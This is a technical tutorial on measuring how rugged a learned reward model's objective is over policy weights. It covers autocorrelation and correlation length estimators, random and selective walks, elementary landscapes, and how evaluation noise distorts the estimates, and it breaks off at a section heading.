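# Measuring how rugged a learned reward or proxy objective is over policy parameters

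## Decide which landscape is being measured

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the program that chooses what to do, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to raise the average score. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. Each value of θ has an average score, so the scores form a surface over all possible values of θ, and training climbs that surface. Ruggedness is how quickly the scores at two points become unrelated as the points move apart. The more rugged the surface is, the less useful a few nearby samples are for choosing the next step.

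The idea of a landscape comes from evolutionary biology, where Sewall Wright in 1932 pictured reproductive success as height above the space of possible genotypes. For neural policies, "the reward landscape" can mean several different surfaces, and a good measurement of one may be useless as a measurement of another.

### The proxy and the true objective

Take a chatbot. It receives a prompt x and produces a response y with probability π_θ(y|x). Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the reward model's own weights. Training fits φ so that the probability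 of a person preferring response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_φ(x, a) − r_φ(x, b)))).

A score difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of about 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

The proxy objective is the average of these scores over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

J_φ(θ) = E[r_φ(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(·|x).

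The true objective, J(θ), is the same kind of average for the quantity that developers actually want, such as considered human judgement or real success at a task. The two objectives can diverge. In over-optimisation, as Lambert describes it, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective improves for a time and then declines. Measuring the ruggedness of J_φ therefore describes the surface that training climbs, and any claim about J needs separate evidence.

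Most training of this kind uses policy gradients. The policy produces some responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The gradient of J_φ is the average of r_φ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to θ. The score enters only as a multiplier, so the update doesn't require differentiating the reward model. Practical versions subtract a baseline from the score to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, and many add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model.

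Evolution strategies (ES) work on the weights directly. At each step the algorithm makes N copies of the policy, adds random noise σε_i to the weights of copy i, and scores every copy. It then moves the original weights along a weighted average of the noise:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i.

Here α is the step size and Z_i is copy i's score minus the population mean, divided by the population's standard deviation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of ES on all the weights of billion-parameter language models. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) ran it on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B with only 30 copies per step and σ = 0.001. ES compares policies a certain distance from θ, so the shape of the surface at that distance matters as much as the slope at θ.

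### Three spaces that share a name

"Parameter space" most naturally means the space of policy weights θ, with the reward model frozen, and that is the main subject here. But the reward model's weights φ are also parameters. Plotting how well the reward model predicts human comparisons as φ varies gives another landscape, which bears on how hard the reward model is to train. This landscape need not resemble the policy's. For example, two reward models with very different weights can compute identical scores, and the policy's landscape is then the same under both.

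The third space contains the things that a model or a test scores, such as responses, robot actions, molecule designs and prompts. *SAGE* (2026), for example, uses a text-embedding model to represent each prompt as a point with 3,072 coordinates, then measures how similar the accuracies of nearby prompts are. The fitted distance scale over which that similarity fades was 0.66 on one task, FiNER, and 0.17 to 0.18 on two others. These numbers are useful for searching over prompts, but they don't show what happens when a policy's weights change.

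It is tempting to infer one landscape from another: if a reward model gives wildly different scores to nearly identical responses, surely the policy faces a wild surface as well. It doesn't follow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a response is a single number y and that the reward model scores it as

r(y) = 0.1y + cos(20y).

This is jagged. Moving y by 0.16 can change the score by 2, while the upward trend contributes only 0.1 per unit. Now let the policy draw y from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation s. Averaging gives

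J_φ(θ) = 0.1θ + e^(−200s²) cos(20θ).

With s = 0.2, the factor in front of the cosine is about 0.0003, and J_φ rises with no visible ripple. With s = 0.05, the factor is 0.61, and most of the jaggedness remains. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the difference between the landscapes comes entirely from the policy's randomness.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version of this smoothing effect for policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions. Averaging over the noise smooths the objective much as heat spreads through a material, with the noise variance in the role of time, and it damps the finest wiggles first. In their experiment with making a simulated one-legged robot stand, too little noise left the surface jagged and too much erased the best solution. Their evidence comes from control problems, so how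 much smoothing a real preference-trained reward model undergoes remains open. The mechanism should still matter for chatbots, because random policies remain central in language modelling (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

A deterministic policy lacks the protection that randomness provides, so J itself can be badly behaved when such a policy controls a chaotic system. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows this for tasks of unlimited length, with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards and a rate λ at which nearby trajectories separate. If λ exceeds −log γ, the paper's theorem guarantees only that a weight change of size δ alters J by at most a constant times δ^p, where p = −log γ / λ. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, p is about 0.1, so making the weight change a million times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of only about four. J may be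 smoother than the bound implies, but it can also have no slope for a policy gradient to estimate.

Wang and colleagues add that J is always differentiable for tasks of finite length with differentiable dynamics. But a differentiable J can still be jagged at the scale of an optimiser's steps. The case with s = 0.05 above is differentiable everywhere, yet it is jagged for an optimiser taking steps of 0.3.

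### Points, neighbours and values

Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality*, define a landscape as a set of candidate solutions, a rule that says which solutions are neighbours, and a function that gives each solution a value. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) uses the same three components. People tend to forget the neighbour rule, perhaps because nobody has to choose one for a physical map.

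Changing which points count as neighbours can make a landscape more rugged even when the values stay the same. In a toy example, each whole number n from 0 to 7 has the value −|n − 4|, so 4 is best. If neighbours are numbers that differ by one, there is a single peak, and the values of neighbours always differ by 1. If neighbours are instead numbers whose binary forms differ in one digit, 3 (011) has the neighbours 2, 1 and 7. All of them are worse, so 3 becomes a second peak, and the average difference between the values of neighbours rises to about 1.7. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) makes the general point that the choice of distance affects the number of local optima. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026) applies this point by comparing the landscapes that different numerical encodings of one piano-fingering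 problem produce.

With neural networks, the landscape can also be steeper around one weight setting than another, even when both produce the same behaviour. For example, if a policy's behaviour depends only on the product uv of two weights, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical behaviour. Increasing v by 0.1 changes the product by 0.1 from the first setting and by 1 from the second, so the landscape measured in ordinary weight distance is ten times steeper in that direction around the second. Real networks with several layers contain many such trade-offs. Measuring distance by the change in output probabilities removes this artefact, but it yields a different landscape, with its own correlation length (the distance over which values stop resembling each other).

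### A slope with a ripple

Researchers use "rugged" loosely. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) applies it to landscapes that have several local optima, an isolated best point and weakly correlated neighbours, all at once. These can come apart, and an invented landscape with a single parameter is enough to show it:

f(θ) = θ + 0.05 sin(40θ), for θ between 0 and 10.

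The slope is 1 + 2cos(40θ), which turns negative once in every ripple, so the landscape is multimodal, with 64 local maxima. It is also very smooth by the correlation measure, because the ripple supplies only about 0.015% of the total variance and values a tenth of a unit apart are almost perfectly correlated across the interval. Lowering the ripple's frequency from 40 to 10, with its amplitude unchanged, removes all the peaks, since the slope then never falls below 0.5. Ruggedness also depends on the region sampled. With the frequency still at 40, the ripple is no longer negligible in a window 0.16 wide, where the steady climb contributes 0.16 and the ripple swings through 0.1. An optimiser whose steps are about as long as the ripple is working at this smaller scale.

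Sharpness is high curvature at one point, so a sharp peak doesn't show that the surface is rugged. The hill −40θ² has no ripples, yet its second derivative at the top is −80, compared with about −69 at each of the 64 peaks.

A landscape is flat where f barely changes. Multiplying f by one thousandth leaves every correlation the same, because correlation divides by the variance. A correlation length reported without the variance therefore can't distinguish large changes in f from tiny ones with the same pattern. Much of a language model's landscape does seem to be nearly flat. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each ES update to their seven-billion-weight model moves it about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one, and the model improves anyway. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. In the toy landscapes of *Continual Reinforcement Learning with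 Neuroevolution* (2026), a problem with 128 parameters of which only two dimensions mattered was no harder than the two-dimensional original.

Evaluation noise is variation between repeated scores of the same θ, caused for instance by sampling new responses, whereas the ripple is the same every time. If a landscape is completely flat but its scores are noisy, measurements are uncorrelated at every distance, as they would be on an extremely rugged landscape. An optimiser gains nothing on a flat landscape with noisy scores, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) proves that ES performs a pure random walk there.

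Whether variation counts as ripple or noise can also depend on what the measurement is for. Dailey and colleagues ran their model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, so its answers were deterministic. They then moved its weights along a random direction and recorded its accuracy on Sudoku puzzles. Much of the variation occurred over distances far shorter than their ES perturbations. Although this variation was real structure in the surface, they modelled it as observation noise because steps as large as those perturbations skip over it. That is reasonable for choosing an ES step, but anyone describing the surface itself would have to count the variation as ruggedness.

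### What to write down before sampling

The objective needs to be specified first, and "the reward" is too vague. The description should include which version of the reward model supplies φ, whether that model stays frozen, and whether the score includes the KL penalty. It should also include the prompts and the sampling temperature, since temperature controls how random the policy is and therefore how much the average smooths the landscape.

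The experimenter also chooses whether to vary all the weights or only a small added set, and whether to measure distance per weight, in total, or by change in behaviour. A perturbation that is small per weight can be large in total. With σ = 0.001 across seven billion weights, the total length is about 84. KL divergence is a common measure of behavioural change, though Lambert points out that it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense.

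The region needs an anchor, the parameter setting around which samples are drawn, and a radius. *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) draws policy weights for control tasks from a standard normal distribution, so it describes the landscape for untrained policies. Dailey and colleagues sampled around checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training, and found that the landscape changed as training went on. Around the starting model, larger perturbations widened the spread of rewards but left the average roughly constant. After 100 steps of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average. A single figure for the whole landscape would have hidden this change, as would assuming isotropy, which means that the surface varies in the same way from every start and in every direction.

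Both of those studies use rewards from simulated tasks or checkable answers. No published work appears to give a correlation length for a learned reward model over policy weights, so there is no standard protocol for measuring one, and the remaining choices depend on what the measurement is for. Choosing σ for ES requires samples at the distances ES will use. Checking whether the reward model misleads the policy also requires scoring the same points with the true objective.

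## Estimate autocorrelation and correlation length

The usual way to measure ruggedness is to wander across the landscape at random and see how long the values along the route keep resembling one another. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, proposed this for evolutionary biology and for puzzles such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The method needs only a value at each point, so it works with any reward model that returns a number. The procedure has four steps:

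1. Start at a randomly chosen point and record its value, f₁.
2. Move to a randomly chosen neighbour, ignoring its value when choosing. Record f₂, and carry on until there are T values.
3. For each lag s, compute the autocorrelation ρ(s), which is the correlation between values s steps apart.
4. If ρ(s) decays exponentially, compute the correlation length τ = −1/ln ρ(1).

Hordijk and Stadler (1998), in *Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, give the estimator for step 3. With f̄ as the average of all T values, it is

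ρ(s) ≈ Σ (f_t − f̄)(f_{t+s} − f̄) / Σ (f_t − f̄)²,

where the upper sum runs over the T − s pairs and the lower one over all T values. If ρ(1) is 0.9, for example, τ is 9.5, so values 9.5 steps apart have a correlation of 1/e, or about 0.37.

The walk has to ignore the objective's values, because a walk that favoured high values would spend most of its time in high regions and describe only those. Weinberger compares the unbiased walk to a physical system at infinite temperature, where barriers don't impede movement. Using a single walk to describe the whole landscape also assumes statistical isotropy, meaning that walks have the same statistics wherever they start.

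### The model behind the formula

It may seem odd that one number, ρ(1), can fix the whole decay. It can if the values follow a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

f_{t+1} − μ = ρ(1)(f_t − μ) + noise.

Here μ is the average value of the landscape. Each step shrinks the deviation from μ by the factor ρ(1) and adds a random change unrelated to anything earlier. The correlation after s steps is therefore ρ(1)^s, which equals e^(−s/τ) with τ = −1/ln ρ(1).

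Weinberger justifies this model with a theorem about stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. If such a process is Gaussian and its next value depends on the past only through the present value, its autocorrelation decays exponentially. Many landscapes are roughly Gaussian because each value is the sum of many fairly independent contributions of similar size. The second condition holds only approximately because the walk can undo its last step, but this is rare when each point has many neighbours.

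The Gaussian condition is more doubtful for a neural policy. Although the mean reward averages over many prompts, a bad change to the weights can spoil the responses to all of them at once, so their contributions aren't independent. A histogram of the values along the walk would show the resulting long lower tail.

Where the model holds, it also predicts the values of a point's neighbours. If a point has value x, and the landscape has mean μ and standard deviation v, the neighbours' values are normally distributed with mean μ + ρ(1)(x − μ) and standard deviation v√(1 − ρ(1)²). For a policy two standard deviations above average, about 46% of random neighbours are better when τ = 200, but only about 16% are when τ = 2. Weinberger tested such predictions by counting the better neighbours along uphill walks on artificial landscapes. On the rugged landscape that the paper plots, the prediction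 was accurate at low values but became less so at high values, where the Gaussian approximation breaks down and where an optimiser spends most of its time.

### A check on landscapes of known ruggedness

The artificial landscapes came from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's N-k model. A point is a string of N bits. Each bit's contribution depends on its own value and the values of k other bits, and the model looks it up in a table of 2^(k+1) random numbers between 0 and 1. The value of the string is the average of the N contributions. The landscape has a single peak when k = 0, while at k = N − 1 flipping any bit replaces every contribution, so neighbouring strings have unrelated values.

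Flipping one bit replaces about k + 1 of the N contributions, so the predicted correlation between neighbours is 1 − (k + 1)/N. Weinberger set N to 96 and compared the predicted correlation lengths with measurements from walks of 2,048 steps.

| k | Predicted ρ(1) | Predicted τ | Measured τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.969 | 31 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.906 | 11 | 11 |
| 48 | 0.490 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The agreement at k = 8 looks slightly better than it is, because the paper prints 11 where the formula gives 10.2. That difference is smaller than the sampling error. For an AR(1) process with a fairly long correlation length, the relative standard error of τ is about √(2τ/T), or 10% here.

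At k = 2, the measured correlation length was too short. Weinberger offers two reasons: the changes from step to step are no longer roughly Gaussian, and the correlation length exceeds √N, which is about 10. On walks longer than √N, some steps flip back bits that earlier steps had flipped, so the number of steps overstates the distance covered. But flipping bits back restores old contributions, which should raise the correlation and make the measured length too long, not too short.

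The small size of the tables, which have only eight entries each when k = 2, seems to be a better explanation. The estimator subtracts the average of the particular landscape, so each entry contributes its deviation from its own table's average. These eight deviations sum to zero. If the current entry is above average, the other seven must be below average as a group, so a replaced contribution has a correlation of −1/7 with the old one instead of zero. This lowers ρ(1) from 0.969 to 0.964 and τ from 31 to 27.5. At τ = 27.5, an estimate from a single walk of 2,048 steps has a standard error of about 4.5, so a measurement of 25 is unremarkable.

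### When the decay is not exponential

Plotting ln ρ(s) against s tests for exponential decay, which gives a straight line. If the line bends, a higher-order autoregressive process may fit. In a process of order p, each value depends on the previous p values, and Weinberger shows that the autocorrelation is then usually a sum of p terms of the form a·z^s. The term with the largest |z| decays most slowly, so it determines the correlation length over long distances.

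Hordijk (1995), in *A Measure of Landscapes*, made this a general procedure by applying the Box–Jenkins approach from time-series statistics. The analyst uses the estimated autocorrelations to choose the form of a model, fits its coefficients, and checks whether the remaining errors are correlated. If they are, the model needs more terms. Hordijk reports the fitted model with statistics on how well it explains and predicts the values, so readers can tell when a correlation length comes from a poorly fitting model.

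Hordijk and Stadler give an example from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to the states of nearby cells. The value of an update rule was the share of 1,000 random starting patterns from which all 149 cells ended up switching on and off in unison. Hordijk had fitted a second-order model to part of this landscape, and it implied

ρ(s) ≈ 0.88 × 0.70^s + 0.12 × (−0.18)^s.

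Most of the variance comes from a smooth component with a correlation length of 2.8 steps, and the remaining 12% comes from a rough component that is almost uncorrelated from one step to the next. Putting the combined ρ(1) of 0.59 into Weinberger's formula gives a correlation length of 1.9 steps, so the rough component lowers the estimate by a third. Some of the rough component may be evaluation noise, because each evaluation used a fresh set of starting patterns.

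The individual terms of such a fit are not very reliable. Hordijk and Stadler tried to estimate each term's share of the variance on a landscape of folding energies for short RNA molecules. Their fitting algorithm put the first term's share between 4% and 11%, depending on where it started, although every solution reproduced the autocorrelations closely. The true share was 4%, which the solution with the smallest error matched. Walks of 10,000 steps were too short even to estimate ρ(s) well on this landscape, so they used walks of 100,000 steps.

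Some landscapes have no correlation length. Weinberger points out that if every piece of a landscape has the same statistics as the whole, ρ(s) decays as a power of s. Any length computed from ρ(1) then depends on the step size, so it is better to report the exponent.

### Elementary landscapes

For one family of landscapes, the exponential is exact and needs no Gaussian assumption. Stadler, in *Fitness Landscapes*, calls a landscape elementary if its values, after subtracting their average, form an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian. This is a matrix that compares each point with its neighbours. When every point has M neighbours, the definition amounts to

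average value of the neighbours of x = μ + (1 − λ/M)(f(x) − μ),

with the same λ at every point. So one random step multiplies the expected deviation from the average by 1 − λ/M, and s steps multiply it by (1 − λ/M)^s. The nearest-neighbour correlation fixes the whole autocorrelation function.

The travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through n cities) has an elementary landscape under two common neighbour rules. If neighbouring tours differ by swapping two cities, Stadler's table gives ρ(1) = 1 − 4/n. If they differ by reversing a stretch of the tour, it gives ρ(1) = 1 − 2/(n − 1). With 100 cities, the correlation lengths are 24.5 and 49 steps, so the landscape is twice as smooth under the second rule, even though each tour has the same number of neighbours under both. Langdon (2010) found support for λ/M as a predictor of how hard an elementary landscape is to search.

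Only a small number of optimisation problems are elementary, as Chicano, Whitley and Alba, in *A Methodology to Find the Elementary Landscape Decomposition of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, point out. But if every point has the same number of neighbours, any landscape that isn't completely flat is a sum of elementary ones. Its autocorrelation is then

ρ(s) = Σ B_p (1 − λ_p/M)^s,

where B_p is the share of the variance that belongs to component p. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact results for amplitude spectra of fitness landscapes*, derived exact expressions for these shares in several models, including N-k.

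This sum shows how much the definition of correlation length can matter. For N = 96 and k = 2, the average shares are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, for components whose correlations shrink by 2/96, 4/96 and 6/96 per step. Weinberger's formula applied to ρ(1) gives a length of 27.5 steps, while ρ(s) reaches 1/e at 30 steps. Stadler, like Hordijk and Stadler, uses the sum of ρ(s) over all lags starting from zero, which gives 33. All three definitions are reasonable, so anyone reporting a correlation length has to say which one they used.

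### From bits to weights

A string of bits has an obvious smallest step, but network weights are continuous and the experimenter has to choose a step length η. The effect of that choice is easy to calculate for an idealised landscape in which the correlation between two points depends only on the distance d between them:

correlation = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

The number ℓ is a length in weight space, and it belongs to the landscape and not to the walk. Now take s steps of length η in random directions. In a space with very many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the start is close to sη². Substituting this for d² gives

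ρ(s) = exp(−sη²/(2ℓ²)) and τ = 2ℓ²/η².

On the same landscape with ℓ = 1, a step size of η = 0.1 gives a correlation length of τ = 200 steps, while η = 1 gives τ = 2. A correlation length in steps therefore can't be interpreted without the step size, and taking smaller steps can make any smooth landscape look smoother. Converting τ back to a distance with ℓ = η√(τ/2) fixes this, giving 1 in both cases.

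Two assumptions in this derivation can fail, and the first is that the dimension is high. With normally distributed steps in D dimensions, the exact result is (1 + sη²/(Dℓ²))^(−D/2). This is nearly exponential in s when D is large, but in one dimension it decays only as 1/√s, because the walk keeps returning to places it has already visited. A network has many weights, but the reward may depend on only a few directions among them, in which case the relevant D is small.

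The other assumption is that the correlation is smooth near d = 0. Suppose instead that the correlation falls as exp(−d/ℓ), which describes a landscape with jagged fine structure. Then ρ(s) = exp(−η√s/ℓ). With ℓ = 1 and η = 0.1, ρ(1) is 0.905, and Weinberger's formula gives a correlation length of 10 steps, but the correlation doesn't fall to 1/e until 100 steps. The estimate is ten times too short because, on a landscape like this, ρ(1) mostly reflects the fine structure rather than anything larger.

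Step length also affects how much scoring is needed, since every step requires scoring another policy on a batch of prompts. If the values follow an AR(1) process, estimating τ to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 40,000 steps when τ = 200 but only about 700 when τ = 2. Longer steps therefore require much less scoring, but if they are too long, they skip over the structure that the experimenter wants to measure.

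### Keep the walk near its anchor

On a finite landscape such as a set of bit strings, an unbiased walk eventually visits every point, and the statistics of the values it encounters converge. But a walk through weight space has no stationary distribution, because its distance from the start grows without bound, reaching about η√t after t steps of length η.

The derivation above assumes that the landscape has the same statistics everywhere. A trained policy sits in an unusual place, so a long enough walk will move from working policies to broken ones, and the measured correlation length will depend on when the experimenter stops. For example, if the reward is linear in the weights, its values along an unbounded random walk are themselves a random walk, and the standard estimator returns a correlation length of roughly a fifth of the number of steps. A walk of 1,000 steps gives about 200, and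 one of 10,000 steps gives about 2,000.

One solution is to reflect the walk off fixed boundaries, which gives it a stationary distribution, although network weights have no natural boundaries. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* describes reflected walks in which every coordinate stays between 0 and 1. The researchers took 50 walks of 5,000 points with a step length of 0.05 and reported both ρ(1) and τ. Such a walk can be slow to reach its stationary distribution. With n coordinates, it needs roughly 81n steps to lose most of its dependence on the starting position. At 100 coordinates that is 8,100 steps, more than the length of each walk.

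A better solution for weights is to pull the walk back towards its anchor θ₀ at every step:

θ′ = θ₀ + c(θ − θ₀) + √(1 − c²) σε.

Here c is a number slightly below 1, σ is the spread per weight, and ε is a vector of standard normal noise drawn anew at each step. If θ − θ₀ has variance σ² in each weight, the pull toward θ₀ reduces it to c²σ² and the noise adds (1 − c²)σ², so the variance stays at σ². The stationary distribution is therefore normal, centred on θ₀ with standard deviation σ per weight. Drawing the first point from this distribution makes it unnecessary to discard early steps.

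The size of the region and the length of the steps can now be chosen separately. With D weights, the region has a typical radius of R = σ√D, and a typical step has length η = R√(2(1 − c)). In the earlier example with seven billion weights, R is about 84, so setting c = 0.995 gives steps of about 8.4.

In so many dimensions, nearly all of the points lie at a distance close to R from the checkpoint, so the walk almost never comes near it. The walk's average reward can be well below the checkpoint's, as it would be around Dailey and colleagues' trained model. Repeating the walk with several values of σ samples the landscape at several distances.

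The pull also sets an upper limit on the correlation length of any landscape. On this walk, a linear reward has ρ(s) = c^s, and a symmetrical bowl centred on the anchor has ρ(s) = c^(2s). These are the counterparts of Stadler's elementary landscapes, and no landscape's autocorrelation decays more slowly than that of the linear reward. The largest possible τ is therefore −1/ln c, or about 200 for c = 0.995.

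The idealised landscape from above, again with ℓ = 1 and steps of 0.1, shows why the limit matters. For the anchored walk, its autocorrelation is close to

ρ(s) = (e^(Kc^s) − 1)/(e^K − 1), with K = R²/ℓ².

In a region of radius 3, this gives τ = 200, the same as the unbounded formula, and the limit is 1,800. In a region of radius 0.3, it gives τ = 17, and the limit is 17.5. τ is lower in the smaller region because that region contains little more than a slope, so the measurement reflects the pull of the walk, not a more rugged landscape. When the measured τ is close to its limit, the experimenter should widen the region before drawing any conclusion about ruggedness.

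### Selective walks

Some researchers prefer selective walks to random ones because selective walks move more like an optimiser. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, used them to study the evolution of image-recognition networks. At each step they generated three random mutants of the current network, trained each one, and moved to the mutant with the lowest training loss. They ran ten 30-step walks for each combination of dataset and mutation type. The mutations changed the network's design or its training settings, and gradient training set the weights, so these results describe a different space from the space of policy weights.

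A selective walk concentrates on the places an optimiser would visit, which helps when a random walk would spend its time among useless networks. But its autocorrelation doesn't estimate the landscape's ρ(s), because Weinberger's relation between the two requires steps that don't depend on the values. Improvement alone also raises the autocorrelation, so a walk that keeps improving will tend to count as smooth. For example, thirty values that climb by equal amounts give an autocorrelation of 0.90 at lag 1 and 0.60 at lag 4.

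Rodrigues and colleagues classed a landscape as smooth, and so probably easy, if its autocorrelation was above 0.15, and as hard if it was below. They took this threshold from a rule of thumb for fitness–distance correlation, a different statistic that compares each point's value with its distance from the best solution. There is no evident reason why the same threshold should suit both statistics.

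Weinberger's landscapes show that the threshold means little unless the lag is specified. With exponential decay, an autocorrelation above 0.15 requires a correlation length of only 0.53 steps at lag 1, but 2.1 steps at lag 4. The N-k landscape with k = 48, where each flip replaces half of the contributions, has a correlation length of 1.4. Its autocorrelation is 0.49 at lag 1 and 0.06 at lag 4, so it counts as smooth at lag 1 but hard at lag 4. In a continuous space, the result also depends on step size. The idealised landscape with ℓ = 1 exceeds the threshold at lag 1 for any step shorter than 1.95.

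Thirty steps are also very few. On a landscape with no correlation, about one walk in seven would have a lag-1 autocorrelation above 0.15 by chance. Taking the median of ten walks, as Rodrigues and colleagues in effect did with their box plots, removes most of that risk.

Their measurements broadly matched the results of the evolutionary search itself. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, mutations to the network's layout gave autocorrelations almost entirely below 0.15 at lags 3 and 4, and most of the corresponding searches oscillated instead of improving. Mutations to the settings of individual layers stayed above the threshold, and most of those searches made progress. Part of this agreement is expected, since the walks and the searches used the same mutations and both favoured networks with lower training loss. A selective walk can therefore serve as a trial run of the optimiser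 that takes little compute. It can rank mutation types or step sizes without a threshold, as long as the walk length and lag stay fixed.

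## Separate ruggedness from evaluation noise

A random walk requires the value of J_φ at every point it visits, but that value is an average over all possible prompts and responses, so nobody can compute it exactly. Experimenters estimate it by sampling prompts, letting the policy answer them, and averaging the scores. For a robot policy, they average over episodes, which are complete runs of the task. Scoring the same weights on a new sample gives a different estimate.

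*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) splits the variance of such scores into two parts. The first, a, comes from the choice of prompts, since some are harder than others. The second, b, comes from variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. With n prompts and k answers to each, the error variance of the average score is a/n + b/(nk), so extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the second term. Below, one evaluation means one answer to a new prompt, and its noise variance is v = a + b.

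### How noise shortens the correlation length

Suppose the experimenter averages m evaluations at each point of the walk. The recorded value is the true value plus an error with variance v/m. If the errors are independent of one another and of the landscape, they add nothing, on average, to the covariance between two points. That covariance is still ρ(s)V, where V is the variance of the true values. But the errors do add to the variance at each point, which becomes V + v/m. Dividing one by the other gives, for every lag s of at least 1,

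ρ_observed(s) = ρ(s) × V/(V + v/m).

If V = 1, v = 9 and m = 3, the error variance is 3, so noise multiplies every correlation by a quarter, and a true lag-one correlation of 0.98 appears as 0.245. Weinberger's formula then gives a correlation length of 0.7 steps, although the true length is about 50 steps.

Putting the observed correlation into τ = −1/ln ρ(1) shows how sensitive the estimate is:

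1/τ_observed = 1/τ + ln(1 + v/(mV)).

On a smooth landscape 1/τ is tiny, so even a little noise can cause a large error in the estimate of τ. With 900 evaluations per point, the noise in the example is only 1% of V, yet the estimate is still 33 steps. Averaging alone would take about 4,000 evaluations per point to bring the estimate within 10% of the true value.

In *Quasi-bistability of walk-based landscape measures in stochastic fitness landscapes*, Werth, Pitzer and colleagues (2018) added noise to test problems and found that measures based on random walks described either the problem or the noise. The correlation length behaves this way because the larger term on the right side of its formula dominates. Longer steps increase 1/τ and make the noise matter less, though they can also skip over structure. According to the review *How far can you go?*, Song and Zhang found the same bias in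 biology, where errors in estimating fitness lead to overestimates of ruggedness.

### Recover the decay with a nugget

The noise factor is the same at every lag from 1 upwards, so it cancels from the ratio of two correlations:

ρ_observed(2)/ρ_observed(1) = ρ(2)/ρ(1).

If the decay is exponential, this ratio equals ρ(1). In the example, the observed correlation at lag 2 is 0.2401, so the ratio is 0.2401/0.245 = 0.98, which recovers the correlation length of about 50 steps.

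Neighbouring lags such as 1 and 2 are a bad choice for estimating τ from a finite walk, because their correlations differ by only 0.005. If the landscape follows an AR(1) process and the noise is normal, estimating τ to within 10% (one standard error) from these lags takes nearly five million steps. Using lags 1 and 50 takes about 35,000, because the correlation is much lower by lag 50.

Fitting an exponential to many lags does the same job:

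ρ_observed(s) = A e^(−s/τ), for s ≥ 1.

Here A can be less than 1. In the example, A is 0.25, and the remaining 0.75 is the nugget, expressed as a share of the observed variance. The term comes from geostatistics, where it describes a sudden drop in correlation as soon as the distance exceeds zero (Pepelyshev, 2010, *The role of the nugget term in the Gaussian process method*). The drop may reflect measurement error or variation over very short distances.

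A Gaussian process, which treats the values at any set of points as jointly normal, can estimate the nugget and the correlation length together. Without a nugget, even a tiny amount of noise can make the estimated correlation length much too short. Pepelyshev simulated 1,000 data sets of eight points each, with correlation exp(−d²/ψ) and ψ = 1.5. The average estimate of ψ was 1.44 without noise but 0.14 with a tiny amount of it, which shortens the correlation length to about a third of its true value. Fixing the nugget at 1% of the variance made the estimates stable, at 0.54 without noise and 0.58 with it, but they were still much too low. This nugget was far larger than the actual noise, so the model treated some of the real variation as noise. Estimating the nugget from the data is safer, and measuring the noise directly is better still.

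Fitting a smooth surface to noisy scores before measuring ruggedness tends to create the opposite bias, making the objective seem less rugged than it is. *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis* (2014) shows that landscapes reconstructed by regression typically have less local ruggedness than the real ones.

### Reduce the noise at its source

More evaluations per point reduce both kinds of noise and leave the average unchanged, but the cost grows in proportion.

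Using the same prompts at every point requires no extra evaluations. A hard prompt then lowers all the values on the walk by a similar amount, and the estimator removes this shift when it subtracts the walk's average. If 6 of the 9 units of noise variance in the example come from differences in difficulty, using the same three prompts at every point cuts the error variance from 3 to 1 and raises the observed lag-one correlation from 0.245 to 0.49. Sida Wang gives comparable figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 6 percentage points if the comparison ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces it to 4, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 1 and 2. Neighbouring policies on a walk are usually more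 alike than two separate models, so the gain should be at least as large.

Fixing the random seed, which determines how the policy samples its tokens, is less reliable. Sida Wang calls it brittle because it works only for exactly the same model, and every point on a walk is a different model. If a small change in the weights alters one token, the policy generates the rest of the response from a different context, and the score can change completely. The resulting jumps are noise, but they recur every time the evaluation is repeated with the same seed, so repeating it can't show that they are noise.

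Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes the randomness in the policy's answers. But it also changes the average score, so the experimenter is measuring the landscape of a different policy. That landscape may be more rugged, because randomness in the answers smooths the average score. Greedy decoding suits a policy that will be deterministic in use, but averaging over sampled responses is better for a chatbot that samples them.

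### The catch in fixing the prompts

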